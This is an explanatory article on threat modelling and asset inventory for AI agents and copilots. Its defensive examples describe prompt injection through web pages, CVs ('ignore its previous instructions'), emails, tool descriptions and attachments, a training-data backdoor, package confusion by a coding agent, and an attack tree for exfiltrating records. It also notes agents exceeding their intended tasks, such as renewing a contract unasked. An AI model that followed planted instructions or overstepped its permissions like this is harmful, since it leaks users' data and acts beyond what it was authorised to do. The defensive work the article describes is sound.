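# Applying application security to AI agents: protecting the most sensitive assets first

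## What application security does, and what AI agents change

Application security is the part of computer security that deals with how someone could make a program do harm, and what its builders can change so that the attempt fails or gains little. Software teams have practised it for decades on websites, banking systems and phone apps. They now also apply it to AI agents and copilots. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. Copilots are AI assistants built into workplace software, which read a user's files and messages and may act on them. Most of the old methods carry over, but they assume that a program can keep its own instructions apart from the text it processes. That assumption does not hold for these systems, and much of the difficulty in securing agents follows from this.

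### The ordinary cycle

An *asset* is anything whose theft, alteration, loss or misuse would cause harm. An online shop's assets include its customers' addresses, the password for its account with a payment company, and the power to issue refunds, which is easy to overlook because it isn't stored in a file. A *threat* is a way the harm could happen, such as someone collecting refunds on other people's orders. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that makes the threat possible, such as a refund page that checks that visitors have logged in but not that the order is theirs. A *control* is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. The shop could add the missing check, and it could also set a daily limit on refunds to reduce the loss if there is another flaw.

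Controls are most needed at *trust boundaries*, the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The shop has one between the customer's browser and its own server. Anyone can alter what a browser sends, so the server must look up the price of a kettle itself and ignore any price sent with the order. *Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access that its present task needs. The program that prints delivery labels should have access to names and addresses but not card numbers, so that a thief who breaks into it can't get the card numbers.

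Work on a new feature usually starts with a design review, before anyone writes code. The team draws the system and asks what could go wrong, often using a checklist such as STRIDE, which names six kinds of threat. The team then has a *threat model*, a written account of what it is protecting, from whom, how an attacker could get at it and what the team will do about it. Programmers then write the feature using patterns they know to be safe. In testing, some tools read the source code for flaws while others send hostile input to the running program, and the two kinds of tool find different flaws. After release, the team keeps logs and watches for unusual activity, such as forty refunds to one bank card in an hour, and uses what it learns in the next design review.

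No team can give everything equal attention, so a good part of the skill is deciding deliberately where to focus. It makes sense for the shop to put more effort into refunds than into the page that lists its opening hours.

### Inside an agent

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as one or more generative AI models combined with "scaffolding software", the surrounding code that gives a model tools and so lets it choose among various actions. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal agency that writes much of the country's technical guidance on security. The terminology is still changing, and a draft that NIST (2026) released in November calls agents "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for Super Intelligence.

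The model only takes in and produces text, in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The software around it, called the scaffolding, does everything else. Suppose the shop sets up an agent for customer service, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The scaffolding combines the shop's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, any notes in the agent's memory from earlier conversations, and the customer's message into one text. From this text the model generates a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. The scaffolding runs the lookup, adds the result to the text, and feeds the whole text back to the model, which may then generate a request for a refund. This repeats until the model produces a final reply to the customer.

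Two features of this arrangement matter for security. First, the model works from a single text that combines what the shop wrote, what the customer wrote and what came out of a database. Second, the model has no direct access to the refund system. It produces a request for ordinary software to carry out, and that software can also reject the request.

A plain chatbot has few or none of these connections. It answers from its training and from what the user types, and a bad answer does harm only if a person acts on it. A copilot also fetches material from the user's mail, documents and calendar, much of it written by other people. Some copilots only read this material, while others can also send replies or change the calendar. NIST separates these two types in setting the scope of its request, which excludes chatbots and document-search systems that do not act autonomously. FDD (2026), a filing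 from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, likewise distinguishes agents from conventional AI applications by their capacity for autonomous action, not by the underlying model. Reading still matters for security, because a copilot that only reads can give its user a false answer that somebody else planted.

### Prompt injection and the database comparison

Suppose someone asks a copilot to summarise a web page with a recipe for leek soup. The page's author has added a line in white text on a white background, asking any AI assistant that summarises the page to finish with a joke about leeks, and the copilot does. This is *prompt injection*, an attack in which instructions hidden in untrusted input change what an AI system does. *Untrusted input* is any content that an outsider could have written, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply. The joke is harmless,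 but the page's author changed what the copilot did without having an account on it or any contact with its user.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a more practical example. Its author, David C, is the centre's technical director for platforms research. In the example, a recruiter's system uses a language model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

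Experienced web developers tend to recognise this, or think they do. It looks like SQL injection, a flaw nearly thirty years old in programs that talk to databases. SQL is the language in which programs give databases their commands. A careless program for the shop might build a command by gluing the customer's typing into the middle of it:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '` … `'`

When a customer types an email address, the database returns that customer's orders. If an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the first quotation mark closes the blank early, and the database runs the rest as part of the command rather than treating it as data. Since one always equals one, the database returns everybody's orders.

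The remedy is the *parameterised query*. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder, `WHERE email = ?`, and sends what the customer typed separately. The database engine fixes the command's structure without using the value, then only compares the value with the email column. The attacker's string finds no orders because no customer has that email address. This works for any hostile string, and nobody has to recognise it as hostile.

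A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. David C explains that a database engine executes instructions and only stores or compares data, whereas a model processes its whole prompt the same way, by predicting the next token from the text so far. Developers can put labels around the untrusted part, but the model processes those labels as tokens too. They can also train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, which makes it less likely to follow a planted instruction but doesn't rule it out. David C describes these methods, along with attempts to detect injections, as efforts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. The methods are still worth using, and David C recommends some of them, but warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

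This argument describes current models accurately and explains why no fix as complete as the parameterised query has appeared. It does not prove that none ever will, and the article claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the same way. An organisation deploying an agent today still has to plan for the models available now, which have no such fix.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges for them. For example, a service that saves reports may have permission to write anywhere on a disk. A user with no right to touch the company's billing file can then destroy it by naming it as the place to save a report. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, in this case by making the service check the user's permissions first. But David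 C calls language models "inherently confusable", so the risk remains after every fix. A sensible designer therefore assumes that an attacker who can get text to the model may be able to call any tool the model can call. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, David C says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

The defence therefore relies mainly on what the article calls deterministic safeguards, or *enforced limits*. These are rules that ordinary software applies outside the model, and they hold whatever the model outputs. In the shop, the refund tool could reject any order that does not belong to the logged-in customer. A *detector* is a model or classifier that estimates whether an input or action is harmful, and it can be wrong. Vendors call both *guardrails*, so a buyer cannot tell from the word alone which one is on offer.

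The article ends with the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but before most had dealt with the flaw. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. David C fears the same will happen with generative AI as companies build it into most of their applications.

### Treating agents as applications

Ben Kliger had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *The Biggest Risks of AI Apps, Agents and Copilots*, a December 2024 essay in Security Boulevard. Kliger argues that defending against prompt injection is "essentially impossible" because there are infinitely many ways to word a trick. Kliger recommends that security teams treat the problem as application security instead, by finding out which agents and plugins exist, checking which of them have excessive permissions or can reach sensitive data, and monitoring what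 they do as they run.

Kliger is chief executive and co-founder of Zenity, and has a commercial interest in this advice. Zenity's profile page, *Ben Kliger*, describes its product as the first application security platform for enterprise copilots. Before the essay appeared, the company had also announced a security product for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its researchers had already used the essay's two new terms, "promptware" and "remote copilot execution", in a talk at the 2024 Black Hat security conference. Kliger's commercial interest is a reason to check each step of his argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

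Kliger's essay calls defence against injected prompts essentially impossible, but the fact that nobody can list every malicious prompt is not enough to show this. Nobody can list every malicious SQL string either, yet parameterised queries defeat them all. An endless supply of attacks rules out only defences that work by recognising attacks. Kliger's conclusion also requires David C's point that the model has no internal separation between instructions and data, which would make recognition unnecessary. The essay is also inconsistent, because it later says that companies must ensure that promptware cannot get in and reach their copilots.

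Its examples are more convincing than its reasoning. A copilot reads emails that its user never opened, including spam, so an attacker only needs to send one. If an employee asks the copilot for a customer's bank details before a transfer, an attacker who has tampered with the file it reads can make it return a different account number. Kliger also cites research that found over 1,000 bots and agents at Fortune 500 companies whose makers could have misconfigured them in ways that expose company data to the internet without a login. A missing login is one of the oldest vulnerabilities and has nothing to do with language models. It recurs here partly because, as Kliger notes, employees with little technical training now build agents with drag-and-drop tools, outside the development process in which a design review might have caught it.

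By 2026 the proposal to extend existing practice had wide support. In January NIST asked the public how to secure agents, including whether any established practices might be unsuitable for them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported the answers in May. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring novel threats, that worry about security is holding back adoption, and that fundamental cybersecurity principles and practices remain relevant but will need adapting.

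*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest of the more than 80 substantive filings by the think tank Technology Policy Institute (TPI), found that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing frameworks rather than build a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university research group, all took this view. Trade associations asked for guidance that is voluntary and not prescriptive. The filings are opinions from people who chose to write in, many of whom had products to sell or rules to avoid, and they don't measure how well any control works. A company that has already paid to comply with one framework also has a reason to prefer extending it. Agreement among the filings carries more weight where it matches an independent technical argument, as it does on one important point. Several filings called for at least one deterministic layer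 of enforcement outside the model, which David C had recommended from inside the British government.

Sources differ on how much application security needs to be adapted for AI. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) states that the controls for AI systems will be largely similar to those for any type of software. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026), written for the Computing Community Consortium, a body of computing researchers, argues that securing agents is in many ways fundamentally different from past work in cybersecurity. The two views are easier to reconcile when particular risks are considered. An agent's login system can have the same flaws as any other, and the same controls repair them, but injected instructions and tampering with training data are new risks.

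Agents also change testing. CCIA (2026), a filing from a trade association of technology companies, points out that an agent can produce different outputs from the same input. If the shop's old refund page passed a test once, it would pass again as long as nobody changed the code. But an agent that resists a planted instruction once may follow it on the tenth try, so passing a test once is little evidence that it will keep resisting.

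One of the new risks NIST lists involves no attacker. A model that nobody has tampered with may still do damage by pursuing the wrong objective, or by meeting the letter of its task but not the intent. In traditional threat modelling, a security team identifies whom it is protecting its assets from. Here the threat is the company's own software, using permissions the company gave it. TPI notes that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

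Whether an outsider tricks an agent or the agent makes its own mistake, the possible loss depends on what the agent can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the potential damage from an agent's failure scales with the trust and permissions its user has granted. An agent that can read only a shop's returns policy can, at worst, misstate that policy. If the same model, with the same weaknesses, had access to the mailbox and the refund tool, it could send the shop's customer list to a stranger and issue that stranger a refund.

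## Listing the assets an agent can reach or affect

The possible loss depends on what an agent can do, so a security team begins by writing that down. It finds the agents in use, names an owner for each, and records the data each one can read, the credentials it holds, the actions it can take and where it can send data. The team can then decide which of those assets deserve the most protection.

### Finding the agents

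Companies usually know about software they bought or their programmers wrote because it leaves an invoice or a code repository, but an agent may leave neither. In *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes agents that arrive as a plugin, a no-code workflow, a feature switched on in rented software, or a quick script that gains access to several systems. For example, a clerk in the shop's accounts department might use a drag-and-drop tool to build an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and enters them for payment. The programmers may never hear of it, and because the agent logs in with the clerk's account, its activity looks like the clerk's in the records.

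A team therefore has to search every place where staff can make or run an agent. These include the administrator's page of each agent-building platform, the list of outside apps that employees have given access to their work accounts, the company's cloud services, and the laptops on which programmers run coding agents. *Agentic AI Threats* (2026), an article by Obsidian Security, a vendor that protects online business software, describes an unnamed company that found 377 Microsoft Copilot agents during a security assessment, none of which appeared in any architecture diagram.

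Surveys suggest that surprises of this kind are common. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% reported high confidence in their visibility. The survey drew 418 responses and was commissioned by the security vendor Token Security (Salivio, 2026, *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*). The headline overstates the result a little, since agents that have been discovered are no longer unknown. The figure also treats a company that found one stray script the same as one that found 377, and it includes companies that never looked in the other 18%. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells login software, found that only 47% of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all their agents. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 21%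 of organisations keep a real-time registry. All these figures come from organisations with an interest in the problem, but none suggests that a complete list is normal.

Each agent on the list needs an owner, a named person who can explain what it is for and decide to switch it off. The agent's builder may be the wrong choice, because builders can leave. Obsidian Security describes "orphaned" agents, whose builders' accounts are disabled while the agents' credentials still work. If the shop's clerk leaves, the invoice agent may keep entering payments with nobody responsible for it. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 professionals, which found that responsibility for agents' access was often fragmented within a company.

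### What to record about each one

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs from the maker of ChatGPT, recommends an inventory that records each agent's owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The guide also asks which destinations the agent can send data to and which low-trust inputs can influence it. For the shop's customer-service agent, the entry might look like this:

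| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Purpose | Answer questions about orders and settle refund requests |
| Data it can read | Orders, addresses, the returns policy, notes from earlier conversations |
| Credentials | A key to the order database and a key to the payment company |
| Actions | Look up an order, issue a refund, reply to the customer, save a note |
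| Destinations | The customer's chat window, the payment company, the company that runs the model |
| Untrusted input | Customers' messages, and anything customers typed into their orders |

Two of these entries are easy to miss. If another company runs the model, the scaffolding sends that company the customer's details each time it calls the model. The agent can also change the notes it reads, so a false note saved today could affect how it treats another customer next month.

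Each action needs its own entry, even when several belong to one service. OpenAI points out that searching support tickets, changing records, sending external messages and administering the service carry different risks, so "has access to the ticket system" is too vague. Its guide recommends a second inventory that lists approved tools, the expected effect of each and the agents that may use it. After approval, an update may allow a connector that could only read files to write them too, and somebody then has to review its entry.

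The team also has to check combinations of entries across the columns. Access to customers' addresses and the ability to send email may each be acceptable alone, but an agent with both can email the addresses to a stranger. An agent that can open any URL can leak data in a similar way without email, because the URL it requests can contain a customer's details.

### Permissions on paper and effective access

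The entries are useful only if they describe what the agent can actually do, which may differ from its settings. Obsidian Security gives an example using Salesforce, a system in which companies keep sales records. An administrator builds an agent to summarise open sales opportunities and makes it available to the whole sales staff. The agent is set up to read opportunity records, but it uses the administrator's credentials whoever is asking, and these give access to everything in Salesforce, including contracts, pricing rules and records related to pay. A salesperson who can't open those records directly can get their contents by asking the agent. This involves no break-in, and a review of the salesperson's permissions would not reveal the problem.

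To find the effective access, the team has to check the permissions of the account behind the connection in each system it reaches. The team can look up those permissions in the system, then try a few requests through the agent while logged in as a junior employee. Obsidian Security claims, without giving a source, that 90% of agents have more privileges than their work requires. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a report commissioned by Zenity, also says that agents often exceed their intended permissions. The Salesforce example is more useful than either claim because a team can test for the same fault in its own systems.

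An agent's permissions can also allow actions that its owner never meant to authorise. OpenAI's guide describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier may be approved and the price under the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. It makes sense to record both what the agent is supposed to do and what it can do. The team could then remove any access beyond the agent's intended job, or require someone's approval to use it.

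### Deciding which assets are critical

Even a modest company will end up with a long list, and security teams had methods for sorting such lists well before agents appeared. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed one called *crown jewels analysis*. Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022) describe it in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* as a way to decide which devices to assess first when there are too many to assess them all.

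The method links four layers: the organisation's objectives, the tasks that serve them, the system functions those tasks need, and the assets that provide those functions. Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)*, adapts it for hospitals facing ransomware and sets out five steps. Analysts gather documents and draft a model, then check its upper layers with senior managers. IT staff and operators supply the lower layers and score the links. Software then calculates the effect of each asset failing. Finally, the analysts try "what if" cases and present the results.

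Managers first compare the objectives in pairs, which produces a weight for each. In Fitzpatrick's hospital example, delivering healthcare gets 0.348, meeting standards 0.279, fair access 0.199 and staying cost-effective 0.174. Staff then score how the failure of each task would affect each objective. By default, 0 means no effect, 30 means a documented workaround would be enough, 70 means the objective would suffer even with a workaround, and 95 means the objective would fail. The average of a task's scores, weighted by objective, gives its general importance.

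That average can mislead. A task whose failure would defeat the cost objective and affect nothing else has an average of 0.174 × 95, or about 16.5, while a task whose failure would require a workaround for all four objectives has an average of 30, although no objective would fail. Fitzpatrick warns that the weights alone do not measure impact. The software therefore simulates the failure of each asset in turn and traces the effects up through the layers. An asset is a crown jewel if its failure would cause a major objective to fail. This process sometimes identifies little-used assets that nobody had considered critical.

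For agents, the question about failure has to cover misuse as well as breakdown. A hijacked agent could use a working refund tool to pay a stranger. MITRE's definition covers this case because it includes an asset's failure to perform as intended. Leaks are also easy to overlook. The shop could keep selling kettles after a thief copied its customer list, so the list will appear critical only if managers have named protecting customers as an objective.

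The US government's standard for rating its own information asks about leaks directly. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, considers three kinds of loss. A loss of *confidentiality* is unauthorised disclosure, a loss of *integrity* is unauthorised change or destruction, and a loss of *availability* is disruption of access. Radack (2004), in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, explains how agencies rate the potential impact of each:

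| Level | Expected harm | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | The organisation still does its main work, noticeably less well; minor damage, financial loss or harm to people |
| Moderate | Serious | It still does its main work, much less well; significant damage, loss or harm, but no death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | It cannot do some of its main work; major damage or loss, or harm to people including death |

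For each kind of loss (confidentiality, integrity and availability), a system takes the highest rating of any information in it. In Radack's example, a purchasing system holds contract information rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, along with routine administrative information rated low for all three. The system therefore gets the same ratings as the contract information.

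For an agent, this rule means that one sensitive source raises the rating of everything connected to it. Radack adds that password files and cryptographic keys need protection at the level of the most sensitive user information. An agent's credentials should likewise get the rating of whatever they give access to. FIPS 199 is for rating information, so it doesn't obviously cover the power to issue a refund. The shop could rate the integrity of its payment records instead, or apply the same three levels to actions.

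Teams that already know which data they are worried about can use the narrower method in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a NIST draft numbered SP 800-154. The method has four steps: describe the system and the data of interest, choose the attack routes to consider, describe the controls against those routes, and analyse the resulting model. NIST closed public comments in April 2016 and said in January 2025 that it still planned to finalise the guide. Lamine Aouad, writing for the threat-modelling company IriusRisk, notes that the method would not cover an outage in a system that doesn't hold the chosen data. It can miss an agent's power to act for the same reason, so the shop would need another way to examine refunds.

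### Intel's asset types and attacker capabilities

These older methods treat an AI model, if they mention it at all, as one more piece of software. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, divide it more finely. The three work at the chipmaker Intel, and they identify eight types of asset that an attacker might target:

| Asset type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The user's message, conversation history, retrieved text, tool descriptions and results |
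| Outputs | Generated text, error messages, requests to tools |
| Output details or explanations | Confidence scores, reasoning steps |
| Datasets | Data for training, validation or retrieval |
| Model parameters | The model's learned weights, its internal values while running, updates during training |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The standards by which developers test and watch the model |
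| Validation or monitoring results | Accuracy reports, known patterns of failure |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's design, data processing and training |

A team thinking only about customer data would overlook some of these assets. A report on where a model fails, for example, would help anyone planning to attack it.

Security teams commonly ask whether an attacker can breach an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The paper splits the first two into four capabilities each and leaves availability whole, which makes nine:

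| Kind | Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Inspect | Read the whole asset |
| Reading | Partially inspect | Read some of it |
| Reading | Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from how it behaves |
| Reading | Monitor | See whether and how often something uses it |
| Writing | Make arbitrary changes | Change any of it |
| Writing | Make limited changes | Change part of it, or change it under constraints |
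| Writing | Influence | Affect it through something related |
| Writing | Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it |
| Availability | Withhold | Prevent access to it |

Under the paper's deliberately cautious rule, a strong capability includes the weaker ones, so an attacker who can change an entire asset can also read it, influence it and add to it. But when analysts describe an attack, they record the weakest capability that would make it work, so that they don't overlook easier versions.

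Most assets have several components, and control of one component usually gives a weaker capability over the whole. Suppose a training dataset combines data from a trusted source and a source that an attacker controls. The attacker cannot see the trusted part and can make only limited changes to their own part, because people inspect it during labelling. The attacker's capability over the whole dataset is therefore *contribute*.

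The same rule describes prompt injection. Many agents receive written descriptions of their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to other software. An attacker who can rewrite one description has complete control of that component. The attacker can't read or alter the user's question, but can add text to the prompt that contains it, which may be enough to hijack the agent. Adding text in this way is called contributing. It ranks well down the paper's ordering of capabilities by strength, but a weaker capability doesn't mean less harm, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call contributing "devastating" for AI.

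Compromising one asset can also compromise others. An attacker can influence the model by changing its training data, or influence the output by changing an input. False validation results can influence the settings that developers choose. A model can also leak secrets from its training data, because it memorises some of that data and an attacker can infer parts of it by studying the model's behaviour. Where several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a planted instruction can reach an agent that never read the document containing it.

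To use the method, a team goes through each stage of building and running the system and records which capabilities an attacker could gain over which assets. For parts that came from elsewhere, such as a ready-made model, the team records its assumptions and the reasons for them, which may include records of how the part was made, the maker's reputation, or how many researchers have examined it. These reasons are matters of judgement, and writing them down lets others challenge them. Separately, analysts list the capabilities that each known attack requires. An attack is relevant if the attacker could gain all of them.

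The paper demonstrates this with a *backdoor* attack on a filter that blocks extremist advertisements. The attacker needs to contribute to the filter's training data so that it learns to pass any image containing a secret pattern. They also need to make limited changes to the advertisements they submit, to add the pattern. An attacker who can influence the training data but can't afford advertising space can't use the backdoor.

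### A case study in document retrieval

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to Enterprise RAG, an open-source design for a system that answers employees' questions from company documents. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means finding relevant text and adding it to the model's prompt. The system takes in documents, email, chat and technical databases. An *embedding model* converts their text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and a vector database stores the lists. When an employee asks a question, the system finds passages whose numbers are similar to the question's, ranks them and gives the best ones to the language model. Detectors check the text before the system builds the prompt and again after the model answers.

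Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list seven assets: the company's data, the embedding model, the vector database, the language model, the data for fine-tuning it, employees' questions and the generated answers. Read access to the vector database could let someone extract sensitive material, and write access, even if limited to adding entries, could let them plant false material. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request to get around the language model's restrictions. The user must be able to write such a request, get it past the detectors and receive the unfiltered answer. The researchers conclude that the database and source documents are strongly protected but that clever wording could get past the detectors, so defensive work should concentrate on that weakness.

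The conclusion is plausible, but the case study does little to test the method. It mostly uses the looser terms "read", "write" and "contribute" instead of the nine capabilities. The jailbreak requires that the attacker can bypass the detectors, which is what the analysis was supposed to establish. Nobody attacked the system or counted how many weaknesses another method would have found.

The paper's rules reveal a second route, which the jailbreak example leaves out. The system reads company email, so an outsider can add to its document collection by sending an email, without seeing anything in the collection, unless something filters the email out first. If an employee's question later brings up that email, it becomes part of the model's input and can influence the answer. The outsider needs no account and never sends the system a question. Strong access controls on the database wouldn't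 close this route, because the system itself puts the email there.

### Starting from assets or from attacks

Teams can also start from a catalogue of known attacks instead of a list of assets. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue for AI systems, arranges attackers' techniques by stage, from reconnaissance to stealing data and doing damage. A team picks an attack and asks whether each step would work against its product.

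Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that a team working from a catalogue of attacks must examine the product again for every new attack, and the number of attacks is growing. A team that records assets and capabilities can reuse that record by comparing it with what the new attack requires. A catalogue is also hard to apply to a model that another company trained without disclosing how, but a team can still write down what it assumes about the finished model. Recording assets and capabilities also makes the work easier to divide. A hardware specialist can report that a flaw would let someone briefly alter a model's weights while it runs, and others can work out which attacks that allows.

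These are good reasons to start with assets, though the paper reports no test in which teams that did so found more problems or finished sooner. The comparison also depends on a catalogue of known attacks, so it won't find attacks that nobody has described, although the team will still know what the agent could lose or damage. The team also needs to update the asset record each time the agent gains a tool.

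Catalogues add information about attackers that an asset list lacks, such as the order of their steps and how they get from a first foothold to their target. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept this and recommend combining the approaches. Schechter, Ballard and colleagues (2024) had already done something similar for ordinary computer systems in *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*. They begin with a system's critical components, then use ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks, to decide which threats to those components matter most. In *Question 1*, part of the same project's guidance, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense uses the example of a fictional ankle monitor that predicts strokes, and the first step is to identify what the device is for.

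The Intel paper's second example, an agent that writes Rust programs, shows why the list must also go beyond the model. The assets include the user's code, the agent's command-line access, and credentials for a private library of software packages. Several of these fit poorly into the eight types, which mainly describe building and running a model. In the example attack, a request leads the agent to add one of the company's internal packages to a project without specifying the private library. The build tool looks first in the public library, where the attacker has published a malicious package under the same name, and downloads that one. The agent only needs to be able to edit a project file and run a build, which is ordinary for a coding agent.

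### Trust and other abstract assets

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also advises teams to start with assets instead of attacks. Its list is broader and names five: users' safety; their trust in the system; the privacy and security of sensitive data; the integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data; and the integrity of an agent's actions and their effects. Microsoft says that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures there cause the most lasting damage. It offers no evidence for the second claim, though the claim is plausible in cases such as a shop whose assistant gives customers false bank details.

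Sensitive data and instructions are easy to inventory because they have locations and somebody can look up who may change them. The integrity of actions takes more work, but the shop can record who may request each action, what conditions must hold and how staff would notice a wrong one. For instance, a refund should go to the person who placed the order and should not exceed what they paid.

Unlike other assets, trust has no location, no permission setting controls access to it, and an attacker cannot steal it directly. A programmer can't act on a row that says "customer trust: high importance". Crown jewels analysis suggests putting trust at the top, among the objectives. The shop can then identify the ordinary assets that customers' trust depends on, such as an accurate returns policy, correct order records, and replies that reach only the right person. Users' safety can also go among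 the objectives. If the shop sells kettles, safety depends partly on the agent having the current safety instructions and not inventing its own.

A list of assets will still miss some of what matters, since customers may lose trust in an assistant for reasons nobody listed. It helps to ask, as Microsoft advises, what the system should never do. The shop might answer that its agent must never send one customer's address to another, or tell anyone to use a kettle that the maker has recalled. A programmer can enforce the first rule in the tool that looks up orders. The second concerns what the agent writes, so the shop will probably have to rely on giving it good information and checking its replies.

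## Drawing the system and finding the threats

Once the shop has listed what an agent can read, change and send, it needs a threat model to work out how those powers could do harm. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, a consultant who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, organises the work around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? A drawing of the system answers the first question. Several methods help with the second, though security specialists disagree about how well the older ones suit agents.

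### The data flow diagram

The usual drawing is a *data flow diagram*, which shows where information goes. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes its four kinds of element: outside parties, processes (running programs), data stores, and the flows that connect them.

The shop's diagram of its customer-service agent might show three outside parties: the customer, the payment company and the company that runs the model. The processes are the scaffolding, the tool that looks up orders and the tool that issues refunds. The data stores are the order database, the returns policy, the agent's saved notes and the log. The team adds arrows and labels each with what it carries. One arrow takes the customer's message to the scaffolding. Another takes the combined text to the model, and a third brings back a reply or a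 request to use a tool.

Next the team marks the trust boundaries, usually as dashed lines across the arrows. The boundary between the customer and the scaffolding is obvious. The one between the model and the refund tool is easier to forget, because the model seems to be part of the shop's own system. But a customer's text may have shaped the model's request, so the refund tool should check that request as carefully as the shop's server checks a price sent by a browser. The saved notes need a boundary too, since customers can influence what they contain. It helps to label each arrow with who could have written its contents, as well as where they are stored.

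Drawing the whole agent as one circle leaves out too much detail, because it hides the arrow from the model to the refund tool and the boundary that most needs a check.

### Six questions for each element

Once the drawing is finished, the team checks each element against STRIDE, a checklist named for the initials of the six threats below. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article from the security-testing company Bishop Fox.

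| Threat | Meaning | Example for the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An outside program poses as the shop's stock-checking agent, and the customer-service agent acts on its messages |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A customer words a message so that the agent saves a false note, which it reads again next month |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | The log records a refund but not the text that led the model to request it |
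| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | The agent includes one customer's address in its reply to another |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | Someone sends thousands of very long messages and uses up the shop's budget for model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A customer plants an instruction in an order, and the agent issues a refund that the customer had no right to |

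The most relevant threats depend on the type of element. A process can suffer all six kinds. For a data store or data flow, the team mostly considers tampering, disclosure and denial of service. An outside party can be an impostor or deny having sent something.

"Prompt injection" is too vague to be a useful description of a threat. A programmer can do more with a sentence that gives the attacker, the route and the harm. For example, a customer types an instruction into the delivery notes, the agent reads it while looking up the order, and the refund tool pays out.

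*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) instead gives each letter a new meaning for AI. Tampering becomes poisoning the model or its training data, information disclosure becomes recovering training data by questioning the model, and elevation of privilege becomes getting around the model's safety training. These threats are real, but a team that used only the new meanings would overlook a thief who reads the order database directly. It could also miss the planted refund, since issuing refunds is part of the agent's job and its safety training may not forbid it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on one chatbot in a test environment, where two fixes cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 15%. That drop measures the effect of the fixes, but it doesn't show that the new meanings reveal threats that the old ones miss.

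### Attack trees

STRIDE produces a long list of separate threats, but many attacks need several things to go wrong together. An *attack tree* shows how threats combine. The analyst writes the harmful outcome at the top and the conditions for it underneath, then breaks each condition into smaller ones. The attacker needs all the branches joined by AND, but only one of those joined by OR.

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, build such trees for agents. They begin with the assets and the harm that would follow from losing each one, then use a data flow diagram and catalogues of known attacks to fill in the branches. Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, browse the web, send messages and keep a memory. They imagine a developer who runs a small booking service and lets OpenClaw answer customers' emails. A malicious customer wants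 the other customers' records, and the tree looks roughly like this:

- Other customers' records reach the attacker. This requires both:
  - The agent follows the attacker's instructions, which are hidden in an attachment to a support email.
  - The agent sends the records out, by any one of these routes:
    - a command that posts them to a website
    - an email
    - an image whose web address contains them, which the developer's chat app loads automatically
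    - a link containing them, which the developer clicks

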